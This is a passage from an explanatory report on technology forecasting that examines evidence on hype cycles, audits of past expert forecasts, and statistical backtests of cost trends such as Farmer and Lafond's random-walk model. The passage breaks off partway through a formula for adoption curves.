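The amount of hype also depends on how much a technology needs from other people. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compared hybrid cars with fuel cell cars and found that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when an innovation requires new infrastructure. Hybrids can use existing petrol stations, so their makers have to persuade only buyers, while makers of fuel cell cars must also persuade somebody to build hydrogen stations before there are customers for them. Large promises may therefore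 mean that a technology requires a lot of coordination, which is a reason to expect a longer wait.

### What a fall in attention says about later use

Attention fell for both fuel cell heaters and hybrid cars, although the heaters were still years from the market and the cars were selling better every year. The odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes clear why a fall is so hard to interpret:

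odds of success after the fall = odds before × (share of successes with a fall ÷ share of failures with a fall)

If attention to nearly every technology eventually falls, a fall is weak evidence about whether a technology will succeed. For example, if 40 percent of technologies succeeded, and attention fell at some point for 90 percent of the successes and 95 percent of the failures, a technology whose attention had just fallen would still have a 39 percent chance of success. These percentages are invented, and no study has measured the real ones on a representative list of technologies.

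A fall in coverage can be more informative about the near term. When the German press lost interest in fuel cells, the expected launch moved from almost immediately to 2010 or later, so anyone still planning for sales in 2003 had good reason to stop. But the useful evidence was why the press lost interest. Fuel cell heaters lasted two years and cost at least twenty times too much, so they weren't going to sell soon. If coverage had fallen because the heaters had become commonplace, the same graph would have been a sign of success.

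Renaming distorts article counts as it distorts Gartner's charts, and in a boom some companies adopt a fashionable label without doing anything new. The database itself may also grow, which raises the count for any topic unless the researcher corrects for it.

### Whether sales dip too

Attention is only half of the hype cycle, and a defender could argue that the cycle should be tested against sales. Marketing researchers have looked for a temporary fall in sales, which they call a saddle. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002), in *Riding the Saddle*, examined many consumer electronics products. Between a third and a half had an early peak in sales, then a trough too deep and too long to be random, then sales above the first peak.

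In their explanation, enthusiasts buy a new product quickly, and sales to them fall once most of them own it. Mainstream buyers listen mainly to one another, so sales to them begin slowly. If sales to enthusiasts fall before mainstream sales pick up, total sales drop for a while, even if nobody is disillusioned. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller reproduced this pattern in a computer simulation of individual buyers, where it depended on how strongly the two groups influenced each other.

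Chandrasekaran and Tellis (2011), in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, used a larger sample of ten household products in 19 countries. They found a saddle in 148 of at most 190 combinations of product and country, or at least 78 percent. On average, the saddle began nine years after sales took off and lasted eight years, with sales down 29 percent at the lowest point.

The saddle comes too late to be Gartner's trough, so it isn't strong support for the hype cycle. The average saddle began when about 30 percent of the market had bought the product. Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau, which comes long after the trough, at about that level.

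The high frequency of saddles is also little evidence about the chance of recovery. A saddle includes a recovery by definition, so a product whose sales fell and stayed down doesn't count as one. The ten products were also established enough to have long sales records in many countries. This is survivorship bias again, because the 78 percent measures only how common saddles are among products that succeeded.

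Sales of a product can fall while its use grows. If a manufacturer sells 100,000 washing machines one year and 71,000 a few years later, the number of households with a washing machine still grows as long as fewer than 71,000 old owners give theirs up. But customers who cancel software they rent by the month also stop using it, so a 29 percent fall in subscriptions to AI agents would be a worse sign than the same fall in appliance sales.

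The causes varied by product. For information and entertainment products, Chandrasekaran and Tellis found evidence for both a gap between groups of buyers and technological cycles, in which a new generation of the technology disrupts sales of the old one. For kitchen and laundry products, technological cycles and recessions both mattered, so some dips had nothing to do with people's opinion of the product. If agents followed the average timing, a saddle would arrive nine years after take-off, too late to affect a one-to-five-year forecast. But software can spread much faster than washing machines did, so that interval may not apply to agents.

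### Whether investment bubbles are regular

Investment is a third measure. Many famous technologies, from railways to the internet, had a speculative boom and a crash. These examples do not show that all important technologies do, because people who compile lists of them usually start from the bubbles.

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019) studied 88 major technologies over about 150 years, including ones that never had a bubble, so they could compare those that did with those that didn't. They identified four conditions under which a bubble is more likely: nobody knows how the technology will make money, inexperienced investors are paying attention, the public can buy shares in companies that specialise in it, and the technology makes a good story.

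On this account, bubbles are common, but not every technology has one. Whether one forms depends as much on the stock market as on the invention. A technology that develops inside large, diversified companies offers outsiders little to speculate on, even if it is important. It could have a bubble later, once specialised firms sell shares to the public.

Hype cycles are hard to count as separate pieces of evidence because they depend on markets. Fenn reported in 2002 that unusually many technologies were in the trough, and attributed this to the late-1990s investment boom, which had brought many of them to market at once. German newspaper coverage of fuel cells peaked in 2001, at about the time that boom ended. If one crash pushes a dozen technologies into the trough, they are closer to one piece of evidence for the hype cycle than to twelve. A recession or a rise in interest rates could also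 push AI into the trough without any news about what AI can do.

Rising investment doesn't prove value either. Issues in Science and Technology's *What's Behind Technological Hype?* points out that the share of American start-ups that were profitable when they went public had fallen to levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. The major ride-sharing companies together lost more than $7 billion in 2018, despite heavy investment and wide deployment, because passengers were not paying enough to cover the cost of the rides.

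### Generative AI

Researchers can test the hype cycle on generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, while events are still unfolding. AI also shows how misleading an apparent peak can be. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles with artificial intelligence as a main subject in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. There were few until 2015. Coverage then climbed to a peak in 2019 and declined, with some fluctuation, into the early 2020s. A few commentators began to wonder whether an "AI winter", a long period of disappointment and reduced interest, was coming.

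Someone who applied the hype cycle in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that AI coverage had peaked in 2019 and expected a long trough before a gradual recovery. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and coverage surged in 2023. ChatGPT was a new kind of product, but it was still called AI. A researcher who counts generative AI as part of AI finds a peak, a dip and then a much faster rise than the hype cycle's slope of enlightenment, while one who counts it separately finds a technology that had barely begun to attract attention in 2019.

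Vicsek and her co-authors also studied the language of 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, during the lull. They call something hype only when coverage is rising and the language is extravagant. The articles were mostly cautious and concentrated on everyday uses, though the tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Journalists were writing less about AI, but they had not turned against it.

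Studies of the period after ChatGPT disagree. Truong collected a large number of tweets about generative AI, scored their sentiment and emotions over time, and presents the result as validation of the hype cycle. Tweets reflect expectations more directly than article counts do. But the tools Truong names, including ChatGPT, had been public for less than three years when the study came out in 2025. That is long enough to see enthusiasm fade and perhaps return, but very short for establishing a lasting plateau. People who post about a new tool also don't represent everyone who uses it.

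Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez reached the opposite conclusion in a study summarised in *Has the AI hype peaked?* by Esade, one author's business school. Gartner had judged that generative AI was past its peak, after which the hype cycle predicts falling interest and investment. The researchers checked this against five public indicators: venture capital, start-up creation, website traffic, Google searches and worldwide news coverage. News coverage fluctuated, but overall they found strong growth. Venture investment in generative AI grew while overall venture funding slowed, and the number of AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion kept increasing.

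The only visible dip was in web traffic, between May and September 2023. The researchers suspect that university holidays caused it, since students were among the users. This is plausible and fits the later recovery, but better models and new features released over the same period could also explain the recovery. A seasonal effect is usually checked by comparing with the previous summer, but ChatGPT did not exist then. Website visits have also become a weaker measure of AI use since Google and Microsoft built AI into workplace software, where people can use it without visiting a chatbot's site.

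The paper attributes the missing trough to developers improving the systems every few months. In the two-curve model, each release starts a new wave of excitement before the last one has faded, so total excitement need not fall. If this is right, attention to AI depends on the pace of releases, and a trough could still appear if progress slowed for a year or two.

These findings count more against where Gartner placed generative AI on the curve at the time than against the shape of the curve. The hype cycle predicts growth before the peak, so a researcher who finds growth may be measuring too early. Later data have not yet shown whether that is the case. Esade cites reports by the data firm PitchBook that AI remained one of the largest recipients of venture capital throughout 2025 and into 2026. Venture capital, start-ups and press coverage also grew together during the dot-com boom, and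 until 2000 none of them showed when it would end.

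## Audits of experts' long-range technology forecasts

An expert's prediction that a technology will arrive by a certain year can be checked once that year has passed, unlike a graph of press coverage, which has no deadline. Several researchers have checked such predictions in old books and reports, and the main audits found hit rates from 10 percent to 89 percent. Some forecasts were better than others, but much of that spread comes from how the auditors counted.

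### Computing was easier to predict

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported how eight experts from industry and universities rated the outcome of each forecast. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes their five-point scale, on which 1 meant "Bingo", 2 "Okay", 3 "Not Yet", 4 "Oops" and 5 "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 did.

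The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications passed, while every other field scored below about 50 percent.

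Albright's explanation is that computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Forecasters could extend those trends and ask how people would use the resulting equipment, but they had no comparable trend for human hibernation. The trends also sustained themselves, because better components made more complex products possible and lower costs let more people experiment and contribute improvements.

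This explanation came after the results, and one field out of nine will always come top. Later audits provide a better test. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about the equipment of ground forces in 2020. The five sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with at least four scores for each prediction. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

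The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded and 30 of the 43 physical ones did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 tries.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they couldn't tell why from their data. Three groups of auditors have therefore found much the same thing in different material. Albright's trends are a plausible cause. Another possible cause is that people word predictions about information technology more loosely. For example, a prediction of "pervasive business use of computers"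 can come true in many more ways than a prediction of an airborne laser that destroys other aircraft.

Extending a trend also works only if the trend is real. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in a blog post, says life expectancy was actually growing by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that growth was slowing.

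### Method and distance

The US Department of Defense had asked the Tauri Group, a consultancy, for a baseline against which to compare new forecasting methods. Fye and her colleagues there checked 310 forecasts and recorded nine attributes of each, such as its method, the type and maturity of the technology, and where the forecast was published. Only the method and the time horizon, meaning how many years ahead the forecast was for, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

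A forecast counted as a success if the event happened close enough to the predicted year:

|actual year − predicted year| ≤ 0.3 × horizon

A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counted as a success if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that, by this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, with almost no difference between those of one to five years and those of six to ten. Only 14 percent of longer forecasts succeeded, even though they were allowed far more error. A 20-year forecast could be six years out and still pass, while a two-year forecast failed if it was eight months out.

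Quantitative techniques produced the most accurate forecasts. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the largest share of events that eventually happened, but the experts were worse at dating them. Fye and colleagues conclude that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods for predicting when.

The Tauri Group then extended the project to 1,055 verified forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), six of the eight methods beat a random guess, and forecasts based on numerical trends again beat those based on opinion. But the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so method and horizon leave most of the variation unexplained.

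Forecasts based on numerical data may also do better partly because people use them on easier questions. An analyst can extrapolate a price only if the product has been on sale for a while, whereas expert panels often get questions for which no data exist. Nobody assigned questions to methods at random, so we can't tell from the audit how much of the advantage comes from the method.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, repeated the earlier audit for forecasts at least ten years ahead, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins had worked on that audit and used the same 30 percent rule. Of 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, the team could verify 435. Trend analysis again did better than expert opinion, and every method did better than uninformed guessing. Forecasts of more than 20 years were no less accurate than forecasts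 of ten. This is consistent with the earlier audit, which found forecasts of more than ten years less accurate than shorter ones, but it suggests that accuracy need not keep falling beyond ten years. The evidence is not entirely new, since *The Year 2000* was one of the 16 documents Mullins used.

### Choosing the next big thing

Picking the ten technologies that will matter most is harder than listing anything that seems likely, as Kahn and Wiener could. MIT's *Technology Review* published such a top-ten list in 2001 and has done so every year since 2003, choosing technologies that it said would "soon have a profound impact on the economy". Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the sales of the 40 technologies on the 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 lists, mostly using 2015 figures.

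Four of the 40 technologies had sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had less than $100 million. Funk found no sales figures for seven others, including "mechatronics" and "untangling code", and decided that the terms were too broad to describe a market. With Funk's threshold of $10 billion, the hit rate is 10 percent of all 40, or 12 percent of the 33 that had a figure. With a threshold of $1 billion, it would be 12 of the 33, or 36 percent.

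Funk also looked for technologies the magazine had missed, which few auditors do. Eight that took off after 2003 had passed $10 billion by 2015 without appearing on its lists. Smartphones had reached $400 billion, cloud computing $175 billion and tablet computers $60 billion. The magazine had therefore named 4 of at least 12 big successes. The true share is probably lower, because Funk took the eight from the business press and did not try to find every miss. The categories also overlap, since Funk treats distributed storage as cloud storage and counts it as a hit, but counts cloud computing as a miss.

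Funk thinks the editors relied too much on university scientists. Many of their picks, such as metabolomics and T-rays, sound like research fields, while the big markets came from products that cheaper chips and faster internet connections had made affordable. This resembles Albright's argument about visible trends. Funk's explanation remains a hypothesis because he did not compare the magazine's picks with a list that someone had made in 2001 using trends in components.

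### Writers who were famous for something else

Lists of great predictions usually feature people who became famous for being right. Karnofsky tried to avoid this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) by choosing three people who were famous for their fiction: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to search their non-fiction for predictions. Arb found 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and paid contractors to help score the predictions in them.

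Karnofsky kept the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got 23 right and 29 wrong (44 percent right), Clarke 129 right and 148 wrong (47 percent), and Heinlein 19 right and 41 wrong (32 percent). In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on telephone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got 1 of 17 difficult predictions right, and many of his easier successes were predictions like ruling out time travel.

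Karnofsky calls this record "fine" for people who were mostly guessing off the cuff, and argues that researchers who spend thousands of hours on a forecast should do at least as well. Calling the record fine is a judgement about how hard the predictions were, and the claim about researchers is an assumption. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of work by a research institute but got 45 percent right, about the same as Asimov and Clarke.

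Those percentages also leave out 69 predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses. Across all three writers, the hit rate is 44 percent without them, 37 percent if they count as wrong and 52 percent if they count as right. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Whether an undated prediction counts as on time therefore depends partly on Arb's choice of horizon.

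### The results side by side

| Audit | Forecasters | Forecasts | Horizon | Judges | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 100 | 33 years | 8 experts from industry and universities | about 45%; about 80% in computing and communications |
| Fye and colleagues | Authors of many public documents | 310 | 1 year upwards | The research team | 38–39% up to 10 years; 14% beyond |
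| Kott and Perconti | Five sources, 1990s | 81 | 20–30 years | 10 US Army scientists | 76%, 81% or 89%, depending on the measure |
| Funk | Editors of *Technology Review*, 2001–2005 | 40 | 10–14 years | Funk, using market reports | 10% |
| Karnofsky | Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 389, plus 69 ambiguous | 30 years or more | Arb Research and contractors | 44%, 47% and 32% |

Only one of these audits, by Fye and colleagues, includes forecasts of one to five years. The scoring rules explain much of why, in the table, forecasts of military technology 20 to 30 years ahead appear about twice as accurate as other forecasters' predictions five years ahead.

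### What counts as a hit

If a 1996 forecast said a certain weapon would exist in 2020 and the weapon appeared in 2005, the Tauri Group would count the forecast as a failure, because its rule allows such a forecast an error of about seven years either way. Kott and Perconti would count it as a success, because they accepted any arrival up to 2020. They also counted a technology as having arrived if any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or experimental use of it. Their 76 percent hit rate therefore applies to forecasts of capability, and forecasters of deployment should expect a lower rate.

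The other two figures use even looser standards. The 81 percent is the share of predictions that scored at least half. The 89 percent is the share that pointed to research that had advanced and still had funding, so a forecast can count as correct even if nobody has managed to build the system it described.

Some of Kott and Perconti's choices made it harder for forecasts to pass their test. They removed caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became an unqualified prediction. They also published in 2018, two years before the deadline, so a few of the forecasts they counted as failures may have come true by then. Albright's rule was also strict. A forecast failed if seven judges rated it "Okay" and the eighth rated it "Not Yet", which gave it an average of 2.125.

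Judges have even more freedom when a forecast is vaguely worded. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* quotes a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met this description in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Judges have no such choice with a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000.

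Peter Diamandis and Luu scored Kurzweil's predictions very differently. Diamandis, an entrepreneur, credited Kurzweil with 127 correct or "essentially correct" predictions out of 147, or 86 percent. Luu scored the list Diamandis cited and put its accuracy at 7 percent. Karnofsky describes two other assessments, of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About half of the predictions for 2009 were rated at least weakly true, but false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

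Luu gave other futurists similarly low marks, including 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 percent for Patrick Dixon. Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which is a fair way to avoid choosing people by their results. But Luu chose the people offered as better forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge with 50 percent, from memory, and acknowledges that this could introduce bias. Choosing them this way also weakens the conclusion that deep knowledge of a field set them apart.

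Arb's scores are also open to argument. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that Arb marked this wrong, although the first person went into space in 1961, perhaps because the scorers had ordinary passengers in mind. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Its scores matched Arb's on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found, and were generally harsher. One model found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs.

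### How hard the predictions were

Forecasters can get a high hit rate by predicting the obvious. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mostly because Caplan made conservative predictions and bet against other people's rash ones. Kott and Perconti's list combines predictions from several authors, and some are near-opposites, so at least one of each such pair is likely to come true. One prediction is that an aircraft will carry an electromagnetic gun, and another is that ground and air platforms will not carry such guns.

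A hit rate is more informative when compared with the score of a simple method. Kott and Perconti describe a rare case where this comparison is easy: 18 scenarios for mental health care that researchers drew up in 1981. Forecasters expected nine to happen within 30 years and nine not to, and they were right about 13, or 72 percent. Tossing a coin for each scenario would get nine right on average and at least 13 right about once in 20 attempts, so the result is weak evidence of skill.

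Comparison with the base rate can also show that a low hit rate is better than chance. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reports a test by Khanbayov and Kurban, who fixed four criteria using data from 2017 to 2021 and used them to pick which research topics would emerge from 2023 to 2025. Only 27 percent of their picks emerged, but the base rate was 13.5 percent, so their picks were twice as likely to emerge as random ones. They also identified 63 percent of the topics that emerged. Out of 1,000 topics, that would mean picking about 315, of which 85 emerge, and missing another 50 that emerge.

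Nobody can do this calculation for *The Year 2000*, because no one asked other well-informed people in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were. There is also no list of every innovation that Kahn and Wiener might have named. Their 45 percent could reflect foresight about difficult questions or mediocre performance on fairly easy ones.

Their confidence is easier to criticise. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser interprets this as an expectation that 90 to 95 of the 100 would come true, and supports the reading with a second list in the book, of "less likely" developments. Kahn and Wiener gave those odds that ranged up to five to one in favour, or 83 percent, so they must have thought the first list more likely still. If they had given every item 90 percent, their Brier score would have been

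0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Giving every forecast a 50 percent probability would have scored 0.25, which is much better. Karnofsky draws a milder lesson, that people often get 40 to 50 percent of interesting predictions right but sound too certain. Both readings support the same adjustment for someone using the forecasts today. For this list, treating long-range developments that experts called "very likely" as roughly even bets would have worked better.

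### Which forecasts get checked

The forecasts that auditors check are not a random sample of what people predicted. Kott and Perconti included Ralph Peters's novel *The War in 2020*, whose accuracy they call "uncanny". People are more likely to remember such a novel, and to include it in an audit, if it turned out to be right. This bias is less of a concern for Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, which was influential long before anyone could check its list of forecasts. The risk is lower still for Funk's source, because the magazine published its choices every year and Funk used all of them from the years covered.

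Auditors also drop forecasts that they can't verify. In its larger project, the Tauri Group verified about half of the forecasts that were specific enough to assess. If 38 percent of those succeeded, the overall rate could be anywhere from 19 percent, if all the unverified forecasts failed, to 69 percent, if they all succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but failures may well be harder to verify, because a technology that never appeared has no launch announcement to find. That would make the published rates too high.

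The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. By this standard, a warning that prompts a government to prevent the predicted event is a success, though an audit would count it as a failure. The standard is reasonable for warnings, but a company deciding whether to buy a product next year needs the date to be right.

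### Late, early or never

In a hit rate, a technology that arrives late counts the same as one that never arrives. *Technology Review* picked natural language processing, software that handles human language, in 2001. Its sales in 2015 were between $1 billion and $5 billion, so it counts as a failure under Funk's threshold. ChatGPT came out in 2022. The editors had chosen an important technology, but a reader who invested in 2001 expecting it to matter "soon" would have waited two decades.

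Errors of this kind bear on a popular saying, that people overestimate what technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term. IEEE's *Technology forecasting*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, presents both halves as established biases. Mullins used a measure that can test the claim about dates:

signed error = actual year − predicted year

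A positive error means the event came later than forecast. If the saying is right, short-term forecasts should mostly have positive errors and long-term forecasts negative ones.

Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to arrive later than forecast as earlier. This alone doesn't refute the saying, because they pooled forecasts over all horizons, so late arrivals in the short term could have offset early arrivals in the long term. But Mullins found the same balance among forecasts of ten years or more, where the saying implies that most events should have come early.

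The calculation omits events that never happened, because they have no actual year to compare with the forecast. Those forecasts were all overestimates, so even this balance makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The records of Kahn and Wiener and of Kurzweil both show people overestimating long-term change. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations failed to arrive within 33 years, and Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were further off than those for 2009, mostly because they were too ambitious.

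The saying may still be true of a technology's total effect on society, which none of these audits measured. Funk's finding that the editors missed smartphones and cloud computing comes closest to supporting it, since they gave no hint of how large those markets would become. But over the same 10 to 14 years, the editors greatly overestimated quantum wires and injectable tissue, so the direction of their errors depended on the technology even when the time horizon was the same.

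## Statistical backtests of trend extrapolation

In the audits of old forecasts, numerical trends did better than expert opinion, but forecasters may have used trends mainly on the easier questions. A backtest avoids this problem by applying the same rule to every technology in a dataset. The researcher picks a past year, makes a forecast using only the data up to then, and compares it with what happened next.

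Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple rule, that a technology's cost will keep changing at its recent average rate. They measured how far costs had strayed from such trends in the past. The rates differ widely between technologies. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no trend, while American nuclear power has become two or three times more expensive.

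### A random walk with drift

The rule is a general form of Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. Farmer and Lafond added chance to it:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*. The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, and is negative when the cost is falling. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10 percent in a typical year. The term *n*(*t*) is that year's random shock, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new level and does not tend to return to the old trend line.

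To forecast *τ* years ahead, one extends the average change over the last *m* years from the latest value:

ŷ(t + τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ, where μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t − m)] / m

The hats mark forecasts and estimates. If *ε* is the difference between the actual and forecast values of *y*, and *K̂* is the standard deviation estimated from the same *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error is:

E[(ε / K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

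The error has two sources. Future shocks contribute *τ*, which grows in proportion to the horizon. The mistake in estimating the drift contributes *τ*²/*m*, which grows with the square of the horizon but shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front allows for the uncertainty in *K̂* and is close to 1 for long records. For a forecast five years ahead, the second bracket equals 10 when the record has five yearly changes and 5.8 when it has 33. Future shocks account for 5 in both cases, and a longer record would not reduce that amount.

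In real data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over, by setting *n*(*t*) = *v*(*t*) + *θv*(*t* − 1), where *v* is a fresh shock and *θ* is the share that carries over into the next year. The variance of the error becomes:

Var(ε) = K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + θ² + 2(m − 1)θ/m)(τ + τ²/m)]

When *θ* is zero, this reduces to *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*). A positive *θ* widens the error bands at horizons beyond about a year.

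### Solar modules as an example

Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Their data had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15, and they set *θ* to 0.63. With these numbers, the formulas give the following forecasts.

| Year | Median price per watt | 68 percent range | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64 to $0.86 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
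| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31 to $0.80 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The calculated chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5 percent, the same figure Farmer and Lafond report. Without the carry-over, it would be about 1 percent.

The ranges are wide even though the trend had lasted for decades. At five years, the top of the 95 percent range is more than six times the bottom. One reason is that solar prices moved far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimate of *K*.

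### Testing the error bands

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they took six years of data, which contain five yearly changes, and forecast its cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved the starting point forward a year and repeated this, making 6,391 forecasts in all. Such short records give poor forecasts, but the aim was to test whether the formula could predict how large the errors would be.

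Farmer and Lafond tested all the ranges at once instead of counting the outcomes inside one. They divided each forecast error by its predicted size and compared the results with the distribution that the model implies, a bell curve with somewhat fat tails. The two agreed well when the model's parameter *θ* was set to 0.63. When they simulated datasets that obeyed the model exactly, 16 to 21 percent of the datasets deviated from the predicted distribution more than the real data did, so chance could explain the remaining mismatch.

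The version without carry-over failed the test, with predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. If errors follow a normal distribution, a range meant to contain 95 percent of outcomes would contain only about 83 percent.

Farmer and Lafond chose *θ* = 0.63 to match the errors they observed, which made a good fit more likely. Averaging the separate estimates for each technology gives a *θ* of about 0.25, which failed the test. The fit at 0.63 is still some evidence, because adjusting one number does not guarantee a good fit at 20 different horizons. A stricter test would set *θ* using half the technologies and check the error bands on the other half.

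Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for costs to come out higher or lower than forecast at horizons of up to 11 years. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, so forecasts from steep trends usually need wide error bands. The drift was −0.02 and *K* was 0.02 for milk production, compared with −0.50 and 0.24 for transistors and −0.84 and 0.83 for DNA sequencing.

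### Competing laws of progress

Under Moore's law, cost depends only on time. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed in 1936 that cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever cumulative production doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law that used only the current year's production did worse at short horizons.

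A law combining Wright's with Moore's fitted the past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is typical of overfitting, in which a more flexible formula matches random variation in the old data. For the remaining laws, forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Wright's and Moore's laws nearly tied because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a rate *r* while cost changes at a rate *μ*, cost is a power of cumulative production with the exponent *μ*/*r*, which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that cumulative production of solar modules grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year and that the exponent was −0.380. Their product is −0.121, the same drift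 as the trend over time.

When Lafond and colleagues backtested both laws on 51 technologies, Wright's did slightly better. But their test of Wright's law used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. *Forecasting Technological Innovation* (Bailey, Bui and colleagues, 2012) also found that production was a better predictor than time in a backtest of 62 technologies, and the result held in random subsets of the data. These studies share authors and probably much of their data, so they are not fully independent.

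The choice of law matters more to a government that can change production. If making more solar modules lowers their cost, subsidising sales will speed up progress, but under Moore's law it won't. The historical correlation between production and cost doesn't settle which law is right, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared models and experts on the same six energy technologies, which the audits of old forecasts could not do. It checked forecasts made as of various past years against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges captured the actual costs better than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, though their record justified less confidence.

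However, all the methods underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts erred in the opposite direction, so there is no standard correction to apply. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from the climate research centre CMCC, reports the researchers' warning that they studied one period and a set of related technologies. Whatever made solar power get cheaper faster than expected may also have affected some of the others.

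### From cost to use

A technology can become cheap without many people using it, so adoption needs its own test. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, assembled 120 histories of adoption, reaching back to the spread of monasteries in the twelfth century. The curve that fitted them best has this growth rate:

r = k × [1 − (Y/L)^β]

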